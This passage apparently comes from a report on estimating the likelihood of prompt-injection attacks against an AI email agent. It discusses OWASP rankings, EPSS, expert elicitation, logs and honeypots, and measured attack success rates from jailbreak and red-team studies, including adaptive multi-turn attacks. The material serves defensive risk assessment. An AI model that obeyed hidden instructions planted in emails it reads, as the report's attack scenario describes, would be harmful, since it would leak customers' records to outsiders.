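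CORTEX then combines this score with five modifiers and runs a simulation, by default 10,000 times for each vulnerability, with slightly different inputs each time. In Muhammad and colleagues' example, the likelihood varies by 10% in either direction, so a 5, the top of the scale, can become anything from 4.5 to 5.5. In the invented example above, plausible assumptions about reporting changed the estimated number of attempts by a factor of 25. A simulation that varies the score by 10% will produce a narrow range of results even when we know little about the attackers.

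### The OWASP Top 10: votes and incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, maintains a ranked list of the ten most important risks for applications built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, and the 2026 edition also used incident records. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that the project tested community expertise "against thousands of real-world incidents", but does not state how much weight it gave to the votes and to the incident records.

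According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents carried 25%. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs, a software security company whose blog quotes Wilson, adds that the project began with 7,714 records, built classifiers to read them, and kept the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The dropped records, about 14% of the total, may not be a random sample, because a victim who never worked out how the data leaked can't describe the attack well enough for anyone to classify it.

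The project leaders defended the split by arguing that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement. With a quarter of the weight, incident data can still move a risk by one tier when it disagrees sharply with the votes. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh because it ranked near the top of the incident record, although voters had put it near the bottom.

Prompt injection, by contrast, ranked first again, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect" in which teams work hard to block prompt injection, so few clear successes reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

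The equation for reports shows how this could happen. If defences cut the share of successful attempts from 1% to 0.1%, reports fall by a factor of ten even if attackers try just as often. But reports would fall just as much if attackers made a tenth as many attempts, or if victims failed to notice nine thefts in ten. A retailer can't tell from the incident count which explanation is right. This matters because if other companies' defences explain the low count, a retailer without them should expect to do much worse than the record suggests.

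CORTEX ranks prompt injection third of 29 groups by incident count, while OWASP's incident data put it outside the top ten. The two projects used different databases and categories, so neither result refutes the other. Still, an assessor who relied only on incident counts could rate the same threat as very common or fairly rare, depending on which database they used.

The published weights aren't enough to reproduce OWASP's ranking either. If the project had averaged the two ranks, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any risk that came second or third on both lists. Sensitive information disclosure, second overall, is probably such a risk, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that votes and incidents agreed closely on it. OWASP therefore probably combined something other than plain ranks.

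The retailer couldn't get T from the ranking even if it were fully documented, because practitioners voted on which risks matter most, which includes how much harm they do. An assessor who uses the rank as a likelihood and then multiplies it by an impact counts the harm twice. The project leaders also told Help Net Security that once a model can call tools and carry memory between sessions, its risks belong on OWASP's separate list for agents. The retailer's agent calls tools, so it falls at least partly outside the ranked list. That list is more useful for checking that the attack trees include each of the ten risks.

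### Scoring the attacker

An assessor can also estimate likelihood by considering the attackers instead of past incidents. OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology, written for web applications, scores eight factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the people who might attack, and four describe the weakness they would use. The average score is the likelihood, which is Low below 3, Medium from 3 to below 6, and High at 6 or more.

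These are plausible scores for an outsider who emails hidden instructions to the retailer's agent in order to steal customer records.

| Factor | Judgement for the email agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the attackers | some technical skills | 3 |
| Motive | high reward | 9 |
| Opportunity | no special access or resources needed | 9 |
| Size of the group | anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | easy | 7 |
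| Ease of exploit | easy | 5 |
| Awareness of the weakness | public knowledge | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | logged, but nobody reviews the logs | 8 |

The scores add up to 59, so the average is 7.4 and the likelihood is High. This seems reasonable for an agent that anyone can email. The assessor needed no incident data, and a colleague who disagrees can see which score to challenge.

The average hides any single factor that would by itself decide how likely an attack is. Suppose the retailer restricts the agent to the verified customer's own records. Stealing other customers' records through the agent is now close to impossible, so ease of exploit drops to 1 ("theoretical"). The total drops to 55 and the average to 6.9, which is still High. If instead the agent can see only the shop's opening hours, motive drops to 1 and the average to 6.4, which is also High, although nobody has a reason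 to attack.

In both cases, one factor should bring the likelihood close to zero, but averaging it with the other seven keeps the score up. The formula R = T × V × C doesn't have this problem because a factor near zero makes the whole product small. OWASP lets assessors weight the factors, but high scores can still offset a decisive low one in a weighted average. Averaging the two halves separately helps. The four attacker factors average 7.5 for the original agent and 5.5 for the agent that knows only opening hours, so the missing motive at least moves that half from High to Medium. Separate averages also avoid mixing how often people will try with how easily they will succeed.

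The scale also doesn't track the number of attackers. "Anonymous internet users" gets the maximum score for size whether a hundred or a million are interested. If someone publishes a kit that lets people with no technical skills attack the agent, the score for ease of exploit rises from 5 to 9, but the score for skill falls from 3 to 1 because the method scores more skilled attackers higher. The average rises only from 7.4 to 7.6, even though attempts might have risen a hundredfold.

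### Forecasts of exploitation

Conventional software security has a much better substitute for a base rate. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes new scores every day.

EPSS depends on CVE, a shared catalogue in which each flaw has its own number. For each flaw, the EPSS team collects information such as its vendor, type and age, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Partner organisations operate sensors that record attempts to exploit particular flaws. A machine-learning model finds patterns that connect the information available on one date with the attempts recorded over the following 30 days, then applies those patterns to current flaws, including those that nobody has yet exploited.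 The data include every catalogued flaw, exploited or not, so EPSS has the denominator that incident databases lack.

The output is a probability over a stated period, so anyone can check it afterwards. If the scores are accurate, attackers will try to exploit about one in ten of the flaws scored at 10% within 30 days. An assessor can also convert a score to a longer period. If a flaw keeps a score of 2% and the 30-day periods are independent, the chance of at least one attempt over 12 periods is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

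The score covers attempts against anyone the sensors can observe, so a score of 22% doesn't mean there is a 22% chance that attackers will use the flaw against the retailer. It also doesn't predict how many times they will try or whether they will succeed. The sensors miss attacks that they have no pattern for.

EPSS does not cover most weaknesses of AI models because they have no entry in the CVE catalogue. A CVE number usually identifies a flaw in particular versions of a particular product, which the vendor can repair. Language models in general are susceptible to prompt injection, and no version is free of it. The retailer's combination of model, instructions and database access is also unique, so nobody else has a reason to catalogue it. Sensors would also have difficulty detecting the attack, because it is ordinary prose that an attacker can rephrase without limit, whereas an attack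 on a web server often contains a recognisable string of characters.

One exception is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that received a CVE number in 2025. It let an attacker extract a user's data by sending an email, which is very close to the retailer's scenario. But Microsoft runs that service and repaired it centrally, so an exploitation forecast for that entry would be of little use for predicting attacks on other companies' agents. The retailer should use EPSS for the conventional software around its agent, such as the mail server, the database and the framework that connects the model to its tools, but a low score for these components isn't evidence that the agent is safe.

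### Asking experts

When there is no incident record, experts can estimate how often attacks will be tried. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, recommend "structured elicitation with calibration" over impressions. In this method, a facilitator follows a fixed procedure so that the loudest or most senior person doesn't determine the answer.

For the email agent, the facilitator would first ask a question with a checkable answer, such as "How many separate campaigns will outsiders run against this agent in the next 12 months?" Each expert answers alone with a low, a central and a high value, and states how confident they are that the true number lies between the low and high values. The facilitator then circulates the estimates and the reasons for them, usually without names. One expert may have assumed that only professional criminals would attack, while another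 was thinking of bored customers. The experts discuss these reasons and privately revise their estimates, which the facilitator then pools. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method.

The choice of pooling rule can greatly change the pooled estimate when experts differ by orders of magnitude. If three experts give central estimates of 5, 50 and 2,000 campaigns, the average is 685, the median is 50 and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 79. The average comes almost entirely from the highest estimate, though raising that estimate further would not change the median. The retailer should keep the individual estimates alongside the pooled one, because the pooled one alone doesn't show that the experts disagree by a factor of 400.

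SaferAI has tried such methods on AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a pilot, it gave experts results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. Its later loss models use a Delphi study in which experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers and the frequency of their attacks, separately from success and harm. Separating these quantities makes the reasoning easier to check, since an expert may know a lot about criminal groups and little about language models. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts, which is cheap, but agreement among runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people because the runs share the same training.

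Calibration is how closely experts' stated confidence matches their results. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. Research on expert judgement has repeatedly found that far fewer do, because people make their ranges too narrow. Knowing a subject well doesn't reliably prevent this.

In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, facilitators test experts' calibration with questions whose answers the facilitators know or will soon know, and experts who do well get more weight in the pooled estimate. Studies generally find that these weights outperform equal ones, though the advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The test questions also need to resemble the one being estimated. Few questions with known answers exist for attacks on AI agents, and an expert who is well calibrated about server break-ins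 might not be about prompt injection. Touzet and colleagues list calibrated expert judgement that works at scale as a priority for future research.

The retailer could write some test questions itself. For example, it could ask the experts how many emails its filter flagged last month, then check their answers against the log.

### Logs and decoys

Of the substitutes for an incident record, only the retailer's own records cover attempts against this particular agent. The retailer can keep every incoming email along with the agent's database queries and replies, filter the emails for likely attacks, and have staff check what the filter flags.

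The filter will miss some attacks, but the retailer can estimate how many by sampling. Suppose the agent receives about 20,000 emails a month. The filter flags 40, and staff confirm that 30 of these are attacks. Staff then read a random 500 of the emails that the filter passed and find one more attack. That rate suggests about 40 missed attacks among all the unflagged emails, or 70 attacks in total. But this estimate is based on only one missed attack, so the 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from about 1 to 220 missed attacks, which means the monthly total could be from about 31 to 250. Reading more of the unflagged emails would narrow the range.

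An empty log can also put an upper limit on the rate of attacks. If attempts arrive independently at a steady rate and the filter catches all of them, six months without a recorded attempt rules out a rate above about six a year, at 95% confidence. The limit is roughly three divided by the length of the period in years. If the filter catches only a fifth of attempts, the limit rises to 30 a year. The retailer therefore has to know what share of attempts its filter catches before it can learn anything from an empty log, and the log will not include attackers who write their emails to avoid the filter.

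Logs can also miss attempts. Staff can mistake a subtle attack for a strange complaint. An attacker may test ideas on a competitor's agent, or on a private copy of the same model, and send the retailer only the email that worked. There are no logs before launch, although the existing customer-service inbox could show how much fraud and phishing the retailer already attracts.

Decoys can fill some of these gaps. A honeypot is a fake system set up to attract attackers, such as an email agent connected to a database of invented customers. If the retailer publishes the honeypot's address only where automated programs will find it, any message it receives is suspect, so attacks are easier to recognise than in a busy inbox. The retailer can also add invented customers to the real database. No legitimate request concerns them, so a query or reply that includes one suggests an attack or an error.

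A honeypot mostly attracts people and programs that attack whatever they find. Someone who wants this retailer's records has no reason to email an unknown address, and a careful attacker may recognise the decoy. The honeypot's count is therefore a rough guide to how often indiscriminate attacks are tried, but it is a poor guide to targeted attacks. The invented customer records reveal an attack only after it has reached the data, and only if it touches one of them, so they can help find successful attacks that nobody noticed but can't be used to count attempts.

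### When the rate changes

All of these estimates describe the recent past, or experts' impressions of it, but the rate of attacks can change quickly when attacking gets cheaper. Suppose an email has a one in 1,000 chance of extracting data worth $50, for an expected return of five cents. An attacker who spends $2 worth of time writing each email loses money. If a program can write and send each one for a cent, the attacker can profitably send thousands. Attempts would then jump from almost none to very many, with no sign of the increase in the previous year's log.

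A steady rise also makes old counts unreliable. If the rate doubles every six months, each year brings four times as many attempts as the year before. A retailer that counted 500 attempts last year should expect 2,000 this year. If the 500 came instead from a database whose most recent complete year was two years ago, the retailer should expect 8,000.

We don't know how fast the rate of attempted attacks on email agents is rising. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them. This is the opinion of an experienced practitioner who is also a security company executive, and it is more about the quality of attacks than their number. The incident data behind the 2026 OWASP list can't settle the question, because a change in the share of attempts that succeed, or in how incidents are reported, would look the same as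 a change in the number of attempts.

The retailer can track its own rate by counting attempts monthly instead of yearly, although small monthly counts vary a lot by chance. Touzet and colleagues similarly recommend updating risk models as new test results and incidents arrive. The retailer could also calculate T under more than one growth rate. If it sees 70 attempts this month, it can expect 840 over the next 12 months at a constant rate, or about 1,800 if the rate doubles every six months.

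Automation also affects what counts as an attempt. If a program sends 5,000 versions of one malicious email, the retailer could count 5,000 emails or one campaign. If the retailer counts campaigns, V must be the chance that a campaign as a whole succeeds, which can be far higher than the chance that a single email does.

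## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

The retailer can measure V, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by attacking its own agent and counting the successes. This makes V easier to estimate than the number of attempts. However, testers can get very different attack success rates (ASRs) from the same agent, depending on how many tries they allow, what they count as a success and whether they adapt their attacks to the agent's replies.

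### Counting by attempt or by goal

The ASR per attempt can be far lower than ASR at k, the share of goals reached within k attempts. In a coding test of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's July 2026 report on its safety tests, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The retailer needs the ASR per attempt if T counts single emails, and ASR at k if T counts campaigns of k emails.

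V and T also have to count the same attempts. In a browser test of an earlier model, Anthropic calculated the ASR as a percentage of only the attacks the model encountered. If the retailer's spam filter removes nine attack emails in ten, the ASR per email sent is a tenth of the ASR per email read. Multiplying the number of emails sent by the ASR per email read would overstate the risk tenfold.

Testers often stop attacking a goal once they have reached it, which saves money but distorts the ASR per attempt. Suppose a red team has two goals, one that it reaches in half of its attempts and one that it can never reach. If it makes 100 attempts at each, about 50 of the 200 succeed, an ASR of 25%. If it stops at the first success, it makes about two attempts at the easy goal and 100 at the impossible one, so one success in 102 attempts gives an ASR of about 1%. ASR at 100 is 50% in both cases,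 because the team reaches one of its two goals.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Someone also has to judge which attempts succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests against three small models that anyone can download, and compared three ways of judging the responses:

- **Keyword matching** counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
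- **A trained classifier** gives each response a risk score, based on examples that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **A second language model**, Qwen3-30B, checks whether the response refuses the request, and how specific and convincing it is.

One of the eight methods translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the response back into English. Its ASR was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 translated the request back instead of answering it. These responses contained no refusal phrases, but they were no use to an attacker.

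No judge was always the strictest. Another method, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, had a success rate of 0% when scored by the classifier and 37.3% when scored by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues had no independently checked labels for the responses, so they don't claim to know which judge was right in each case.

The number of tries changed the results as much as the judge did. On one model, a method that keeps rewording the request succeeded for 64% of the requests with up to 25 tries, while the science-fiction method succeeded for 32% with one try. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both methods at most five tries, rewording succeeded for 16% and science fiction for 66%. They also cut the rewording method from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

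They then sent one model each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. With a single try per request, all three judges had counted no successes for this model. With 100 tries, the Qwen3 judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and keyword matching did for all of them. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. The experiments covered only small models and weren't repeated, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

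More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, it will report at least one success for 63% of goals after 100 tries at each, even if no attack ever works.

The retailer's test is easier to judge because its goal is concrete. The red team can fill a test database with invented customers and have a program search every outgoing reply for their details. The program could still miss an address that the agent abbreviated or encoded, so staff should read a sample of the replies it doesn't flag.

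### The formula for k attempts

The formula for the chance of at least one success in a year also gives ASR at k, if the k attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, p:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Published tests of commercial models let us check these assumptions. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the procedure. Gray Swan used competition attacks that had worked on several models and measured the ASR at one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports ASRs of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, respectively. The table compares these and later figures with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt ASR.

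| Model and test | ASR at 1 | Attempts (k) | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, 2025 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

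The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and by more when there are many attempts. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even if the 0.2% for Opus 5 were really 0.15%, the formula would still give 2.2%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4.5 an ASR of 16.5% at 100 attempts on the same benchmark, down from 63%, after Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected errors in the grading. The newer chart covers only indirect attacks, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads. The 2025 card charted these together with direct attacks and jailbreaks, so the corrections may not account for the whole drop.

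### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula fails because some goals are much harder than others. In another test of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. The ASR was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, for which the formula gives a 66% chance of success within 200 attempts. But all the successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked, so ASR at 200 was only one in 14, or 7%.

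A similar mix could explain the 2025 figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose that 63% of the goals have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the rest are impossible. The ASR would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100, almost exactly as reported. Further attempts would achieve almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining goals would be impossible.

When some goals are harder than others, ASR at k can't be higher than the formula gives for the average p, as long as the attempts at each goal are independent and each goal's chance of success stays constant.

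The formula errs on the safe side only for the average across goals. The retailer cares about one goal in particular, the theft of customer records, which could be one of the easy ones. In the single scenario where Opus 5 was vulnerable, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time, while the formula with the average ASR gives 10%. An assessor should therefore ask for results by scenario and use the result from the scenario closest to the real deployment.

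### Extrapolating to more attempts

Testers can rarely afford as many attempts as a determined attacker, so researchers have looked for a curve that predicts ASR at large k from tests at small k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied data from repeated attempts at 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt on its own, the results behaved as the formula predicts. For most models, however, the average across all the prompts followed a power law:

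−log(ASR at k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Researchers fit the constants a and b to each model's results. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of goals that attackers haven't yet reached. With b = 0.5, attackers need 100 times as many attempts to reduce this share to a tenth of its value.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a curve requires the number of goals with a single-attempt success rate of p to be proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ when p is close to zero. This means some very hard goals always remain. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law because attackers succeeded with every prompt within the available attempts, leaving no such goals.

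This also suggests a more efficient way to forecast ASR. Testers estimate the single-attempt success rate for each goal, including goals they never reached, fit a distribution to those rates, and use it to calculate ASR at any k. On artificial data where the true b was known, this method's error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting the curve directly.

For Opus 4.5, a rough power law through the 2025 results at one and ten attempts predicts a 68% success rate at 100 attempts, much closer to the reported 63% than the formula's 99%. It predicts 87% at 1,000 attempts. The mix of easy and impossible goals described above fits the same data at least as well, but it predicts that the rate stays at 63% at 1,000 attempts and beyond. Only a test with more attempts could show which prediction is closer.

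Researchers disagree about which curve to use. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) summarises two other fits from the same year. Feng and colleagues extrapolate a power law from 100 attempts to 1,000, and Halder and colleagues report that the power law eventually gives way to faster, exponential growth. Biroli argues that there is no clean power law, because b drifts as the number of attempts grows, and that the exponential growth may only reflect the limited number of prompts in the test. Each single prompt follows an exponential curve, so once attackers have succeeded with all but a few prompts, those few make the average exponential too.

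In Biroli's own model, extremely hard prompts are rarer than a power law requires, so b slowly increases. If this is right, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate the success of attackers who make very many attempts. Biroli's model, fitted on up to 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results for 10,000 variations well. But the tests used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and most of the tests added random noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which someone sending an email can't do.

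All these curves describe an attacker who makes repeated, independent attempts with one fixed method. Biroli notes that his model doesn't cover attacks that improve step by step. The retailer should therefore test with as many attempts as it expects from an attacker or, if that is too expensive, report the range of results from different curves.

### What a result of zero proves

Sometimes every attempt in a test fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate the test hasn't ruled out at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

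If 6,000 attack emails all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 3/6,000, or 0.05% per email. An attacker who sends 10,000 similar emails could then expect up to five successes.

The bound also depends on how many of the attempts were different. If the red team sent 60 emails 100 times each, it has tested those 60 thoroughly but learned little about other emails. Counting each email once gives a bound of 3/60, so up to 5% of such emails could work at least occasionally.

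Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 has the same structure. Professional red-teamers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded when the model ran with "auto mode", a safeguard that checks incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/1,290, or 0.23%, if each attempt is counted separately, and 3/129, or 2.3%, if each scenario is counted once.

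The scenario figure is safer to use because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed together. Without auto mode, 3.7% of attempts (about 48) succeeded, all in only 11 scenarios. On average, more than four of the ten attempts in each of those scenarios succeeded.

Headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* are therefore more optimistic than the data justify. The test result is consistent with red-teamers succeeding in one of every 43 similar scenarios. Anthropic offers auto mode only in some of its own products, so a retailer that builds its own agent on the model should look first at the result without auto mode, which was 11 of 129, or 8.5%. That figure is still for web browsing, not for answering emails.

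Running more attempts in a test can't make up for leaving out an attack that someone later invents. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that withstood all 720 attempts in a commissioned test, which put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.4%. A researcher's new attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

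### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The same thing happened to one of Anthropic's tests. In November 2025, an automated attacker called Shade had an ASR of 0% on computer-use tasks against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts), even with 200 attempts per scenario. The test could no longer measure improvement, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. By February 2026, the ASR for the same model in the same mode was 28.0% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200.

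Judging by the published percentages, the original test had 14 scenarios and therefore 2,800 attempts. The upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR) was about 0.1% per attempt. The stronger attacker's ASR was about 260 times that, so zero successes in the original test were poor evidence of what a better attacker could do.

Anthropic has also retired the Gray Swan benchmark behind the 2025 figures, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement contains 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios. The drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 therefore reflects a change of test as well as a change of model. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were both tested on the newer benchmark, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% at 15 attempts is a fairer measure of progress.

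Both Gray Swan benchmarks are static tests, because they reuse stored attacks that worked on several models. "15 attempts" means 15 of these attacks, none of which is adapted to the model's earlier replies. Anthropic warns that static tests can give a false sense of security, citing a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, who found that adaptive attacks could get past twelve published defences.

Even a test with an adaptive attacker can be partly static. In the coding test of Opus 5, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might succeed in more than 13 of them.

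Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests also favour the attacker in some ways, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points apply only partly to the retailer. An outsider can't see the agent's instructions, but can write to the agent from many addresses, read its replies and practise on a private copy of the same model.

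*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) compares a single attack attempt with repeated adaptive ones. In its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the replies to its earlier attacks and can change its approach, but the defender treats every message as new. The retailer's agent would be in the same position if it handled each email separately.

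The ASR was between 0 and 1% on the attacker's first turn and between 8.3 and 19.0% over 15 rounds. Some of this increase would come from having more attempts, even if the attacker learned nothing. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 14%. Only rates above about 14% clearly require something more than repetition, though repetition would explain less of the increase for a model whose first-turn rate was much lower than 1%.

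The defenders also had different weak points. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall ASR of 8.3% and GPT-5.4 had 11.1%, a difference that Jain and colleagues treat as negligible. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals, 36 to 80% and 1 to 30%, are wide but don't overlap. A retailer choosing between these models by overall ASR could pick the one that is more vulnerable to attack on the retailer's own task.

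The results also depend on the choice of attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone. Most of these attacks had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a static test would probably have missed them.

Cisco found a similar result when it tested 15 commercial models. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the ASR for GPT-5.4 was 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations in which the attacker could adjust. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it was 64.9% for single messages and 30.9% for conversations. The two tests used different prompts, so conversation alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, the models ranked differently on the two tests, so the retailer can't use one result to predict the other.

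### From a success rate to a likelihood level

A level for V means little without the number of attempts behind it, so the retailer should write "Low against 200 emails" instead of just "Low". It can set the level in four steps:

1. Choose the attacker's budget, k, and decide what the attacker can see between attempts. The retailer's logs, expert estimates and the cost of sending an email can all help.
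2. Have the red team run whole campaigns of k attempts at the goal that matters, changing the attack after each reply.
3. Calculate the 95% upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed.
4. Look up that bound on a scale fixed before the test.

The retailer might use this scale, though other organisations could reasonably choose different limits.

| Upper bound on campaign success | Level |
|---|---|
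| Below 10% | Low |
| 10 to 50% | Moderate |
| Above 50% | High |

Suppose the budget is 200 emails and the red team runs 30 separate campaigns to steal another customer's record. If all 30 fail, the upper bound is 9.5% and the level is Low. If three succeed, the measured rate is 10%, but the upper bound is about 24%, so the level is Moderate. Because the red team tests whole campaigns, the retailer doesn't have to assume that the emails within each one are independent. The campaigns do need to differ from each other, with several people or attacking models running them.

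If the retailer has only an ASR per attempt, it can put the upper bound for the closest scenario into the formula. After 600 failed test emails, the bound is 0.5% per email, which gives 63% for a campaign of 200 emails, so the level is High. After 6,000 failed test emails, the bound is 0.05% per email, which gives 9.5% for the same campaign, so the level is Low. As a rule of thumb, a Low level requires about 30 failed test attempts for every attempt in the attacker's budget.

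This shortcut isn't valid for an attacker who learns from failures, so a static test alone shouldn't lower a level. It can raise one, because a real attacker could send the same emails. If stored attacks succeed in most campaigns, the level is High without further testing. If they all fail, the retailer still needs an adaptive test before calling the level Low. It also needs a new test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the agent's access to data.

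The level applies to one campaign, but the likelihood in a risk matrix covers a whole period. If the retailer expects 20 independent campaigns a year, each with a 9.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 86%. So V can be Low while the yearly likelihood is High. The number of campaigns may also change once attackers encounter the defence, since some will give up or move to another company.

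## Rating risk when the attacker responds to the defence

The likelihood of a successful attack on an email agent depends partly on decisions attackers make after they have seen the defence. Terrorism researchers argued about how to rate such risks in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their papers are about bombs, pathogens and ports, so this section has to adapt their arguments to the email agent. The fit is imperfect because terrorist attacks are rare and take long preparation, whereas someone attacking an email agent can try again within a minute.

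### Engineering methods and opponents who choose

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that originated in the study of reactor accidents. The analyst draws a tree of possible events, assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies along the branches. The formula R = T × V × C (risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence) is a short version of the same idea.

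The formula works well for storms. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains V using the flood defences of New Orleans, where V is the chance that they fail under a storm's load. In Hurricane Katrina, the surge overtopped some levees, and others collapsed at lower water levels because the soil under them was weak. The soil did not affect the hurricane's strength, so an engineer can estimate T and V separately, but an attacker who knew about the weak soil would have targeted the levees built on it.

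In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment using an 18-stage probability tree, in which experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' own decisions. The National Academies' 2008 report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, criticised DHS for treating those decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on how much damage the attack would do, although terrorists choose attacks for the damage they cause. The report recommended calculating attack probabilities from a model of the attacker's choice instead of asking experts to estimate them. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) also distinguishes uncertain hazards from adversaries who observe weaknesses and adapt their plans.

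### Correlated factors

Cox, the critic of risk matrices, turned to the three-factor formula in the same year as the committee's report. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its factors. An assessor who multiplies an average T by an average V gets the right number of successes only if the two are uncorrelated. In general:

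average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V

The covariance is positive when attacks are most frequent at the times they work best. This will happen if attackers can recognise those times.

Suppose the model behind one company's AI agent alternates monthly between a strong version that nobody can manipulate and a weak one, and attackers can tell which is running. They send no emails in strong months and 2,000 in weak ones, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a theft. The averages are 1,000 emails a month and a 0.1% chance of success, so the formula gives one theft a month. But each weak month brings four thefts and each strong month none, so the true average is two. A second company's agent receives a steady 1,000 emails a month, each with a 0.15% chance of success, which gives 1.5 thefts. If every theft costs the same, the formula wrongly ranks the second agent as the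 greater risk.

Cox also objects that risks calculated this way can't be added together. Two routes might lead to the retailer's customer database, and a thief needs only one of them. Adding the two risks counts that thief twice, and blocking one route removes less risk than the figure calculated for it. He also argues that the numbers for T, V and C are subjective and ambiguous, and that scores can't show how to divide a budget well, because a large risk may cost much more to reduce than a smaller one.

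A measured success rate can mislead too, because it depends on who chose which attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show this with hypothetical records of two types of attack, in which the defender sees only the top row.

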